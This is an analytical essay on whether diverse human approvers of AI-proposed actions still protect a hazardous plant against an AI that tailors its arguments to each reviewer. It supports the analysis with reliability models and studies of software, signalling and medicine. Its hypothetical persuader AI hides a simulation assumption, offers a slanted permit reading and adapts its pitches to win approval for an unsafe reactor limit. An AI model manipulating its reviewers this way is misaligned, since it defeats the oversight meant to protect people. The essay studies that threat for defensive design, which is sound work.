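# Does using different kinds of reviewers protect against an AI that tailors its arguments to each of them?

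## What does it mean for human reviewers to fail together?

Human oversight of an AI system often requires one or more people to approve an action the system proposes before it happens. When the action could do serious harm, designers tend to require several approvals, because one person may catch a problem that another misses. They also commonly use reviewer diversity, which means choosing reviewers who differ in training, role, values or information so that they err on different cases. This approach comes largely from industrial safety, where the usual hazards are leaks, fires and honest mistakes. An AI system that argues for its own proposals is a more unusual hazard, because it can give each reviewer a different reason to approve. People disagree about whether reviewer diversity still offers protection in that situation.

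Suppose an AI system that helps run a chemical plant proposes raising the temperature at which a reactor shuts down automatically. The reactor has been stopping too often, and each stop loses a day of production. A process engineer, a company lawyer and the operations manager must each approve the change. The change is unsafe because the cooling system can't keep up with the reaction above the present limit. Each reviewer has a different way of noticing this. The engineer might check the heat balance, the lawyer might find the old limit in the plant's operating permit, and the manager might know that the night shift needs longer to respond than the proposal assumes. Each reviewer is a human barrier, meaning a person whose approval the plant requires before a hazardous action and who counts as one layer of protection. The unsafe change goes through only if all three approve it.

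### Where an approval sits among the defences

The usual picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others rely on people, such as surgeons and control room operators, or on procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. In the plant, each approval is a slice, and a hole is a kind of bad proposal that the reviewer would approve that day.

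A bow-tie diagram arranges the same defences along a chain of events. CASA's *Using our bowtie risk analysis*, written for Australian civil aviation, explains that the centre of the diagram is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, written for Australian military aviation, separates preventative controls, which stop a threat from causing the top event, from recovery controls, which limit the harm afterwards. Either kind can be something people do. For the reactor, the threat is a shutdown limit set too high, the top event is a runaway reaction, and the consequence might be an explosion. The three approvals are at the far left, before anyone has touched the equipment.

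Safety specialists disagree about whether a check like this counts as a barrier. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS, accepts "verification barriers", in which someone confirms that conditions are safe before a risky activity starts. *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), written by process-safety consultants and engineers, is stricter. It requires an active barrier to detect a threat, decide what to do and act on the decision, and to be effective, independent and auditable. It lists cross-checking among the "safeguards", a lesser class of controls that support barriers without meeting those tests. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) adds that a barrier must be able to stop the event on its own.

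This last test is a problem for reviewer diversity. The lawyer's approval is a full barrier against the unsafe limit only if the lawyer could spot the danger and refuse without help from the others. If the permit doesn't mention temperature and the lawyer can't read a heat balance, the lawyer will approve whatever the engineer approves, so the lawyer's signature adds no protection against a flaw that only an engineer can see. Choosing reviewers who differ gives them different blind spots, but it can also bring in people who have a very large blind spot exactly where the danger is.

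### What independence is worth

Suppose each of the three reviewers misses 10% of bad proposals. This is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. INERIS reproduces figures from an industrial standard that gives a 10% probability of failure for an operator responding to an alarm, 1% or less for a trained person who is not under stress, and 50% or more for a person under stress. None of these figures comes from people reviewing AI proposals.

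If the reviewers err independently, the lawyer is no more or less likely to miss a bad proposal when the engineer has missed it. The probabilities multiply, so the three together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of bad proposals. Each added reviewer cuts the share that gets through by a factor of ten, which is why several mediocre checks can look as effective as one excellent check.

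The multiplication stops working once the failures are correlated. Two barriers show correlated failure when they fail on the same case more often than the product of their separate failure rates. For two reviewers who each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1−p)

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. The first term is the chance of a double failure under independence. In the other term, p(1−p) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is the extra chance of failing together.

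With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the sum is 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.028, so the pair lets through 2.8% of bad proposals, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Once the first reviewer has missed a bad proposal, the second has a 28% chance of missing it too, rather than 10%. The correlation of 0.2 accounts for nearly two thirds of the double failures.

The correlation can also be negative. If two reviewers with 10% failure rates never missed the same bad proposal, ρ would be about −0.11 and no bad proposal would get past both. Using different kinds of reviewers is meant to push the correlation in that direction. A plant that lowers ρ from 0.2 to 0 gains as much as one that keeps ρ at 0.2 and trains both reviewers to miss about 4% of bad proposals instead of 10%.

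These calculations show directions and rough sizes and are not forecasts. McLeod and Randle describe bow-tie analysis as a qualitative method that does not quantify how reliable a barrier is. One of their examples is a warning in a family doctor's computer system. They judged that trying to quantify its reliability would be futile because so many different things could make it fail.

### Common causes and the beta factor

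Reviewers can fail together without talking to one another. A common cause is one event or condition that makes several barriers fail at once. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that this matters because it can cancel the benefit of having spares. Nuclear analysts look for groups of components that one cause could disable, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes the members of such groups as usually similar in things like mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The case for diversity follows almost directly. If similarity lets one cause disable several components, using different components should be safer, and so should using reviewers who went to different schools and answer to different bosses.

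It holds only in part, because something outside the reviewers can also make them fail together. Reason wrote that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in whoever is present. He traced many of those circumstances to "latent conditions", which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and may appear as time pressure, understaffing or fatigue. If the plant's managers allow one hour for every approval, the engineer, the lawyer and the operations manager are all short of time.

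AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US agency for healthcare research, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. Hospitals guard against it by following conventions for labelling X-rays, marking the patient's skin at the first meeting with the surgeon, and checking the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, a hurried technologist may mislabel the X-ray, and the site may go unmarked because the patient is unconscious. These people have different jobs and make different mistakes, but the same emergency causes them all. An AI can likewise make reviewers fail together by giving each of them a different wrong reason.

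The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include a common cause in the calculation. It splits each component's failures into a share β (beta) that comes from a common cause and a remainder that is independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from a software maker, states the central assumption that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad proposals and β = 0.1. A tenth of those misses come from the common cause, so 1% of bad proposals get past every reviewer, however many there are. Each reviewer also misses another 9% independently. Three reviewers together let through about 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.07%.

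| Number of reviewers | Bad proposals approved if independent | Bad proposals approved if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

If reviewers fail independently, the third removes nine tenths of the remaining danger. With β = 0.1, the third removes about two fifths and the fourth almost nothing, because the failure rate can't drop below the 1% that the common cause contributes. After the first two or three reviewers, the plant would do better to look for the common cause than to hire another reviewer.

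The model is crude because a hard case may well fool two reviewers out of three, and the beta factor doesn't account for that. But unlike the correlation formula, it can be used to calculate how often three or more reviewers all fail together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine.

INERIS reaches a similar caution by rule of thumb. It rates a human barrier at confidence level 2 at most, meaning a hundredfold reduction in risk. Two such checks, if independent, would add up to level 4, a ten-thousandfold reduction. But INERIS limits repeated checks before a risky activity to level 3, on the grounds that the people doing them may come to informal arrangements out of mutual trust. It applies this limit even when the checkers work in different departments, as when a production operator carries out a chemical test and the company's laboratory then repeats it.

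### When the source of the error is also making the argument

All of this assumes that hazards aren't tailored to the people meant to stop them. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes Reason's model as stressing randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That is a little unfair to Reason, who thought that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns. But he attributed those patterns to bad working conditions, which don't search for holes in the defences.

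An AI system can be wrong about the reactor in different ways, which place very different demands on its reviewers. It may make an honest error, such as using an outdated figure for the flow of cooling water. The error doesn't depend on who will read the proposal, and a reviewer who happens to check the figure will catch it. The system may instead present a fixed misleading argument, such as a selective list of plants that raised their limits without trouble. This argument favors approval, but it is the same for every reviewer, and one who knows about the plants missing from the list can still resist it.

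The hardest case is a source that adapts its arguments to each reviewer. It gives the engineer a simulation with one generous assumption buried in it, the lawyer a reading of the permit under which the change needs no notice to the regulator, and the manager a forecast of the production days saved. If the engineer objects to the assumption, the system offers a new simulation. An AI source under review is a persuader when it tries to win approval for something that reviewers should refuse. A source that sticks to one misleading argument is also a persuader, but the dispute over reviewer diversity is mostly about persuaders that adapt.

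Tailoring, which researchers also call personalisation or microtargeting, means changing an argument to suit the individual who will hear it. This is different from whether reviewers all receive the same argument. A common argument is one text or case that every reviewer receives, while separate arguments are different texts or conversations that go to different reviewers, whether or not they suit the people who get them. If the system accidentally sent the lawyer's text to the engineer, it would still be using separate arguments, but they would be badly tailored.

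The persuader attacks what the reviewers know. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system can reduce risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The plant's reviewers may have the other three and still approve the unsafe limit because what they know about it came from the persuader. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new experiments, calls for independent verification channels before an AI system takes high-risk actions. INERIS has a similar requirement, written with valves and alarms in mind, that the event that sets off an accident must not also weaken the barrier against it. A persuader produces both the bad proposal and the argument for it, so on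 a strict reading of this requirement, a reviewer who depends on that argument wouldn't count as a barrier.

### The two arguments

The case for reviewer diversity runs roughly as follows.

1. People who differ in training, role, values or information fail on different cases.
2. A bad proposal has to get past every reviewer.
3. So a bad proposal that fools one reviewer will usually meet another who catches it.

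The challenge to it starts from the persuader.

1. A persuader can tailor its arguments.
2. For each reviewer, there is some argument that would win a wrongful approval.
3. So a persuader can find an argument for each reviewer, and their differences don't stop it.

The challenge, as stated, is too strong. Its second premise is a matter of degree, measured by the acceptance probability, which is the chance that a given reviewer wrongly approves after a given argument. Even the best available argument may have a low acceptance probability for an engineer who reruns every simulation from raw plant data. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Even if the right argument exists, the persuader may not know enough about the reviewer to find it, and reviewers who compare notes may discover that they have heard incompatible stories.

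The first premise in the case for diversity covers only which cases people get wrong when the argument they see stays the same, but a persuader can change the argument. By doing so, it can raise each reviewer's failure rate, so the estimated chance that they all fail can be too low even if their failures stay uncorrelated (ρ = 0).

Tailoring arguments and using different kinds of reviewers both depend on people having different weak points. If everyone had the same one, a persuader would have no need to tailor its arguments, and a plant would gain nothing by choosing an engineer, a lawyer and a manager as reviewers over three engineers.

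## Do different reviewers make different mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them?

Using different reviewers works only if they fail on different cases. Software engineers have tested a version of this assumption unusually thoroughly, because they can run a program on a million cases, far more than a lawyer could review. Their results apply fairly well to reviewers, since in both situations several people work separately on the same problem, and the system fails when they all get the same case wrong.

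### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer wins. The method assumes that programs written separately will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. To be accepted into the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from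 all of them.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, a figure that follows from the paper's test statistic. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

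About half of all the faults affected at least two programs. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every one of these common faults turned up at both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from classmates learning the same bad habits from the same lecturers. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. Some of these mistakes were ordinary gaps in understanding. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities.

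Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had originally written that the result might not extend to other programs and that it did not make multiple versions useless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial common failure.

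*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that Knight and Leveson also used the same data to calculate how reliable every possible trio of their programs would have been under majority voting. The average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some trios were still considerably worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular trio would perform.

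### Why separate work still fails together

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives an example that would suit the chemical plant. An emergency cooling system has two similar pumps and needs only one. An engineer who sees that the first pump has failed to start should now be more worried about the second, because the first probably failed due to harsh conditions, which are bad for both pumps. If the pumps failed independently, the first failure wouldn't change the chance of the second.

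Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out the same reasoning for programs. They gave each input x a value θ(x) (theta), which is the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty function. For the plant, θ(x) could be the share of qualified process engineers who would wrongly approve bad proposal x. If the plant picks two of these engineers at random and they don't confer, the chance that both approve x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the bad proposals the plant might receive gives

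P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over proposals and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty varies from one proposal to another. The first term is what simple multiplication predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every bad proposal is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately made versions fail independently only in that case.

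The two engineers have no influence on each other at any point in this calculation. They never meet, and on any single proposal one engineer's verdict carries no information about the other's. Their failures are correlated only because some proposals are harder than others. In the worst case, a tenth of bad proposals would fool every engineer and the rest would fool none. Each engineer would then miss 10%, and so would a panel of fifty. (The beta factor would be 1.)

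This is a serious problem for the idea that the plant can make reviewers independent by keeping them apart. Separation stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but it doesn't help with proposals that all of them find hard.

### Reviewers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let different versions come from different methods of working. Each method has its own difficulty function, so a case can be hard for people who use method A and easy for people who use method B. The chance that one of each fails on the same case becomes

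P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose half of the plant's bad proposals have a flaw in the chemistry, such as a wrong heat balance, and half have a flaw in how the plant is run, such as too few people on the night shift. A process engineer misses 2% of the chemistry flaws and 18% of the operating flaws. The operations manager's rates are the reverse, so each of them, working alone, misses 10% of the bad proposals.

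Two such engineers both miss a chemistry flaw with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and an operating flaw with probability 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324, for an average of 1.64%. An engineer and a manager both miss either kind of flaw with probability 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, or 0.36%. Two independent reviewers would both miss 1% of flaws. The covariance is the difference from that rate, which is +0.0064 for the two engineers and −0.0064 for the mixed pair.

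When an engineer approves a bad proposal, the problem is probably an operating flaw, because nine out of ten of the engineer's misses are. A second engineer would miss it 16.4% of the time, compared with only 3.6% for the manager.

The first section described a lawyer who can't read a heat balance. We can use the same formula to calculate how much that lawyer's signature adds. Suppose the lawyer misses every chemistry flaw but only 2% of operating flaws, because operating flaws tend to break a condition of the permit.

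| Pair of reviewers | Both miss a chemistry flaw | Both miss an operating flaw | Both miss, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| Two reviewers who each miss 10% of both kinds | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Engineer and manager | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Engineer and lawyer who misses 2% of operating flaws | 2% | 0.36% | 1.18% |
| Engineer and lawyer who misses 10% of operating flaws | 2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

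The first lawyer misses 51% of all bad proposals but is still a better partner for the engineer than a second engineer who misses 10%, while the less careful lawyer is a worse one. So a very different reviewer can be worth having despite poor average accuracy, but only if that person is very good at something the others are bad at. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012) reports this trade-off between diversity and accuracy in three sets of computer simulations, where every change that made the group of simulated decision-makers more diverse also made the individuals less accurate.

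However, a mixed pair never does worse than the average of the two uniform pairs. For any two miss rates a and b on the same case, (a − b)² is never negative, so ab is never more than the average of a² and b². If two engineers together are as good as two managers together, one of each is at least as good as either pair, and better if engineers and managers find different flaws hard to catch.

All of these results depend on the plant's rule that every reviewer must approve. Littlewood and Miller found no similarly simple result for systems in which two out of three decide, and Littlewood and colleagues noted in their 2001 review that a diverse trio can do worse than a uniform one under majority voting. The unanimity rule also blocks more sound proposals, since they too need everyone's approval. If each of three reviewers wrongly refuses 5% of sound proposals, and their mistakes are independent,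 the plant loses about 14% of them.

Designers probably can't count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues say it may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", since a designer would need data on many versions to show that it exists. They report that the two universities' difficulty functions were positively correlated in the Knight and Leveson data. The correlation was negative in an experiment where researchers had planted errors, but they describe that experiment as rather contrived. They still recommend deliberate differences, because reducing a positive covariance is also an improvement.

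### People who check in different ways

The most direct evidence on mixed pairs of people comes from railway signalling. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) draws on an experiment in which researchers taught 88 computer science students the basic principles of signalling, then trained half of them to check code by reading it and the other half to test it by running it. Each student looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs, each with eight faults copied from ones the researchers had seen in the field. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

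Some faults were much easier for one group to find than for the other. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. The paper used the miss rates for individual faults to calculate what share of the faults different pairs of reviewers would miss.

| Who looks for faults | First program: faults missed | Second program: faults missed |
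|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair is best for both programs, even though the covariance is slightly positive in the first. In the second, the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had described makes the pair better than it would be if its members made mistakes independently.

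Most of the benefit comes from adding a second person rather than from using a different kind of reviewer. In the first program, adding a second checker cuts the misses by 17.7 percentage points, and replacing that second checker with a tester cuts them by another 3.6. In the second program, the figures are 18.7 and 7.4. The mixed pair was more than four times as good as the uniform pair in the worked example, but here it misses only 15% to 29% fewer faults than two checkers do.

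The results for pairs were also calculated, on the assumption that a checker and a tester working on the same program wouldn't influence each other. Nobody observed such a pair at work. An experiment with sixteen faults and a group of students is also weak evidence of how a lawyer and an engineer would review a reactor. Still, few experiments compare mixed with uniform pairs, and this one has the great advantage that its two groups came from the same pool of people.

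### What pooled diagnosis adds

Medicine has much more data on second opinions. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined radiologists' separate readings of mammograms under three voting rules. Each rule recalled more of the patients with cancer than a single radiologist did. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled doctors' and medical students' diagnoses of structured online cases. Groups of two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than single specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields.

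This is good evidence that several judgments are better than one, but much weaker evidence about the effect of reviewer diversity. Wolf and colleagues combined radiologists' judgments only with those of other radiologists. The result for non-specialists compares a group with one person, so both the number of people and their expertise differ. Isolating the effect of diversity requires comparing a mixed group with a uniform group of the same size, which the signalling experiment allows.

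Some of the medical work examines how similar a group's members should be in accuracy. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that groups reading spine images beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate, and did worse than that member when accuracy differed too much. This finding is easy to misread here because it concerns only how often people are wrong. Two readers who are wrong equally often may be wrong about entirely different patients, just as the engineer and the manager are wrong equally often but about different cases.

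A weak member also does less damage under the plant's rule than in a pooled vote. Two mediocre radiologists can outvote a good one, but two mediocre reviewers can't approve a proposal that a good one has refused. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group judgment, recommends giving more reliable members more weight in a vote. The plant instead gives each reviewer a veto, and some proposals are wrongly refused as a result.

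These studies are also limited because the doctors gave their opinions separately and the researchers combined them afterwards. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, likewise simulated their groups of general practitioners. The results therefore apply to people who make up their minds alone. Hospitals try to get similarly independent judgments when a second nurse checks a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. If the second nurse sees the first one's calculation and merely agrees with it, the second check adds little. Even if the second nurse starts afresh, two nurses who do the same sum in the same way are more like two reviewers of the same kind than two of different kinds.

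### Do shared training and habits cancel the benefit?

A sceptic could accept all this but argue that real reviewers are more alike than their job titles suggest, because they went to similar schools, read the same guidance and work for the same company. Engineers, lawyers and managers may all assume that a proposal with a neat table of figures is probably right.

The evidence gives this objection a good deal of support. The programmers in the 1986 experiment had varied backgrounds. Those who already had degrees had studied subjects that included mathematics, biology, astronomy and management science, and their work experience ranged from none to more than ten years. They still made the same mistakes in geometry. The signalling fieldwork found something similar among professionals. Engineers translating track layouts into computer-readable labels made mistakes both when they wrote labels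 and when they independently checked their colleagues' labels.

The benefit is smaller than multiplication suggests, for the reason the objection gives, but it doesn't disappear. The signalling students shared much of their training and many habits, yet a different method of checking was enough to change which faults they missed.

The two experiments suggest that differences in method help more than differences in background. Programmers from different universities and with different degrees still produced common faults in the 1986 programs, while people from the same pool made different mistakes when given different tasks. The experiments were quite different, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Neither tested whether differences in age, sex or nationality matter. Under the covariance formula, a demographic difference helps only if it changes which flaws a person finds hard to spot,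 which it might well do. For example, someone who has worked night shifts may know that the alarm is hard to hear from the canteen. The benefit would then come from that knowledge, which the plant could look for directly.

### What the rules ask for

Standards differ a lot in what they count as a different reviewer. NUREG/CR-6303, the NRC's 1994 method for analysing reactor protection systems, lists six kinds of diversity, including human diversity, which mainly concerns the people who design, build and test the equipment. It ranks a different design company as the most effective form of human diversity, followed by a different management team in the same company, different designers, and different testers or installers. This ranking is based on organisational distance, and Knight and Leveson's experiment at two universities suggests that distance alone may achieve less than expected.

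IEEE Standard 1012, which covers checks on software, uses a similar idea. As Ghanem describes it, the verifier must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem objects that these kinds of independence are stand-ins for what matters, which is whether the verifier and the developer miss the same faults. He is mainly concerned with AI models that share training data, but the point applies equally to two engineering firms that hire from the same university.

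Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't require them to differ from each other, so two officers who took the same course and compare faces in the same way would satisfy it, although they would probably struggle with the same pairs of faces.

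According to the 2001 review, the 1992 civil aviation guidelines were stricter, letting a company claim credit for diverse software only if it could demonstrate the specific benefit. A plant could hold its reviewers to the same standard. Ghanem proposes a ratio it could use, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the reviewers failed independently. In the worked example, the ratio is 1.64 for the two engineers and 0.36 for the engineer and the manager.

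Measuring how often two reviewers miss the same flaw takes many cases. If the plant slipped 500 flawed proposals into the normal flow, it should expect the two engineers to both miss about eight, and the mixed pair to both miss about two. Recording which kinds of flaw each reviewer misses alone, as the signalling researchers did, would take less work. Either method shows how the reviewers handle flaws like those in the test proposals and the arguments that came with them.

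## What does a persuader gain from giving each reviewer a separate argument?

An AI system that gives each reviewer a different argument may avoid the objections that make a mixed panel useful. How much it gains depends mostly on how differently the reviewers respond to the same argument. A small model shows why, using probabilities chosen for illustration rather than taken from experiments.

### Two reviewers and two arguments

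Let p_i(a) be reviewer i's acceptance probability for argument a. An "argument" here means everything the persuader tells that reviewer, including its replies to objections. Assume that both reviewers must approve and that they decide independently once they have heard their arguments. With a common argument, the persuader picks the text that gives the highest product:

P(both approve) = max over a of [p₁(a) × p₂(a)]

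With separate arguments, it picks the best one for each reviewer:

P(both approve) = [max over a of p₁(a)] × [max over a of p₂(a)]

In this model, the persuader never does worse with separate arguments than with a single shared one, because it can always send both reviewers the same text. It does no better if the same argument is the best one for both.

Suppose the AI at the chemical plant has two arguments for raising the reactor's shutdown limit, a technical one based on a simulation and a legal one based on the permit. The engineer wrongly accepts the technical argument with probability 0.6 and the legal one with probability 0.1. For the lawyer, these probabilities are reversed. If the AI sends both reviewers the same argument, the probability that both approve is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, whichever argument it chooses. If it sends the technical argument to the engineer and the legal one to the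 lawyer, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

| Panel | Acceptance of better and worse argument | One text for both | The best text for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer and lawyer | 0.6 and 0.1 | 6% | 36% |
| Two engineers | 0.6 and 0.1 | 36% | 36% |
| Engineer and lawyer | 0.30 and 0.25 | 7.5% | 9% |
| Two engineers | 0.30 and 0.25 | 9% | 9% |

When all reviewers read the same argument, replacing an engineer on the panel with a lawyer cuts the persuader's success rate from 36% to 6%. When each reviewer gets a separate argument, the replacement makes no difference, so tailoring removes the benefit of the mixed panel.

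In the lower half of the table, tailoring helps the persuader much less. Each reviewer accepts the argument that suits them better with probability 0.30 and the other with probability 0.25, so tailoring raises the persuader's success only from 7.5% to 9%. The mixed panel offered little protection even without tailoring, because a single text worked almost equally well on both reviewers. Tailoring helps only under varied response, meaning that the same argument works better on some people than on others.

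Larger panels magnify the difference. Suppose the operations manager joins the panel and responds best to an argument about lost production. With rates of 0.6 and 0.1, a common argument wins all three approvals 0.6% of the time and tailored ones 21.6%, 36 times as often. With rates of 0.30 and 0.25, the figures are 1.9% and 2.7%. Whether tailoring is a serious threat therefore depends on which rates are closer to those of real reviewers, and only experiments can show which.

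The AI could also put the simulation and the permit in one document, which counts as another common argument in the formula. This document would work as well as two separate texts if each reviewer read only the familiar half, but it would do worse if the engineer disliked the legal half or checked it with the lawyer.

### When the persuader has to guess

A persuader can tailor its arguments well only if it knows who it is talking to. Suppose the AI identifies each reviewer's type correctly with probability r, and its guesses about the two reviewers are independent. Each reviewer then accepts with probability 0.6r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.5r, so the AI wins both approvals with probability (0.1 + 0.5r)². At r = 0.8 this is 25%, compared with 36% if the AI always identifies both types correctly.

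At r = 0.5 the AI picks each reviewer's text at random, yet it still succeeds 12.25% of the time, about twice as often as with one text. One text always suits one member of the mixed pair and puts off the other. Separate random picks give both reviewers the right text a quarter of the time, when the AI succeeds with probability 0.36, and give both the wrong text a quarter of the time, when it succeeds with probability 0.01. The AI gains far more in the first case than it loses in the second. In Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula, a single text chosen at random gives the pair a covariance of −0.0625, which helps protect against the AI, and sending separate texts removes it.

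Choosing each reviewer's argument separately at random doesn't help against a uniform panel. If the AI faces two engineers without knowing their profession, it succeeds more often by picking one text at random and sending it to both (18.5%) than by picking at random for each (12.25%). Separate random choices also barely help against the mixed pair if the acceptance rates are 0.30 and 0.25, raising the AI's success from 7.5% to 7.56%.

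A plant could try to keep r low, but it can't easily hide who its lawyer is, and a reviewer's questions will often reveal their profession. The AI would find it harder to identify differences that don't show up in a job title, such as an engineer's experience of a particular accident.

### What tailoring can't undo

The persuader can't fool the whole panel more often than it can fool its most resistant member. Suppose the engineer reruns every simulation from raw plant data, so that even the best argument persuades the engineer to approve wrongly only 2% of the time. The AI then succeeds at most 2% of the time, even if the lawyer and the manager approve everything. If the lawyer and the manager each accept the best argument 60% of the time, all three wrongly approve 0.72% of the time. The plant would need ten reviewers with a 60% acceptance rate to do as well.

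This assumes the 2% chance covers the whole exchange. If the AI could try ten different arguments, each with an independent 2% chance of success, it would persuade the engineer about 18% of the time.

Different kinds of reviewers can still help against an AI that tailors its arguments perfectly, if they resist persuasion on different cases. Suppose the AI knows an engineer and an operations manager perfectly and always sends each of them the best available argument for a flawed proposal. The engineer accepts 5% of proposals with a chemistry flaw and 60% of those with an operating flaw. The operations manager's rates are the reverse.

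| Panel | Chemistry flaw gets through | Operating flaw gets through | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 0.25% | 36% | 18.1% |
| Engineer and manager | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The mixed panel is six times as good, even when the AI tailors its arguments. If the AI can also choose which kind of flaw to slip past the reviewers, the mixed panel is twelve times as good, because the AI would always try an operating flaw on two engineers, and no kind of flaw is as easy to get past the mixed pair.

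Tailoring therefore defeats some differences between reviewers but not others. If an engineer and a lawyer differ only in the kinds of argument they like, they offer no protection against a persuader that knows their preferences. An engineer and a manager still protect the plant if each knows something that no argument can explain away. In this example, one of the two nearly always knows too much to be persuaded, so the premise that some argument would win over each reviewer usually fails.

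### Two meanings of correlation

People sometimes say that tailored persuasion makes reviewers' failures correlated, while the two-reviewer model assumes that the engineer and the lawyer decide independently after hearing their arguments. Both can be true, because failures can be correlated across all the proposals the plant receives even if the two decisions are independent within a single attack.

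Suppose the AI attacks the panel by trying to win approval for 1% of the bad proposals that reach it, and the other 99% contain honest errors. Each reviewer accepts a proposal with probability 0.5 during an attack, which is the rate from the earlier example for an AI that identifies reviewers' types correctly 80% of the time. Each accepts a proposal with an honest error with probability 0.02. The reviewers decide independently in both cases.

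On average, a reviewer wrongly approves 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.48% of bad proposals. If two reviewers' failures were independent across all proposals, both would fail on 0.0248², or about 0.06%. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.02² = 0.29%, nearly five times as many. The correlation ρ between their failures is only about 0.09, but 86% of the double failures come from the 1% of proposals that the AI attacks.

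| Number of reviewers | Bad proposals that all approve | The same, if failures were independent across all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48% | 2.48% |
| 2 | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0015% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 0.00004% |

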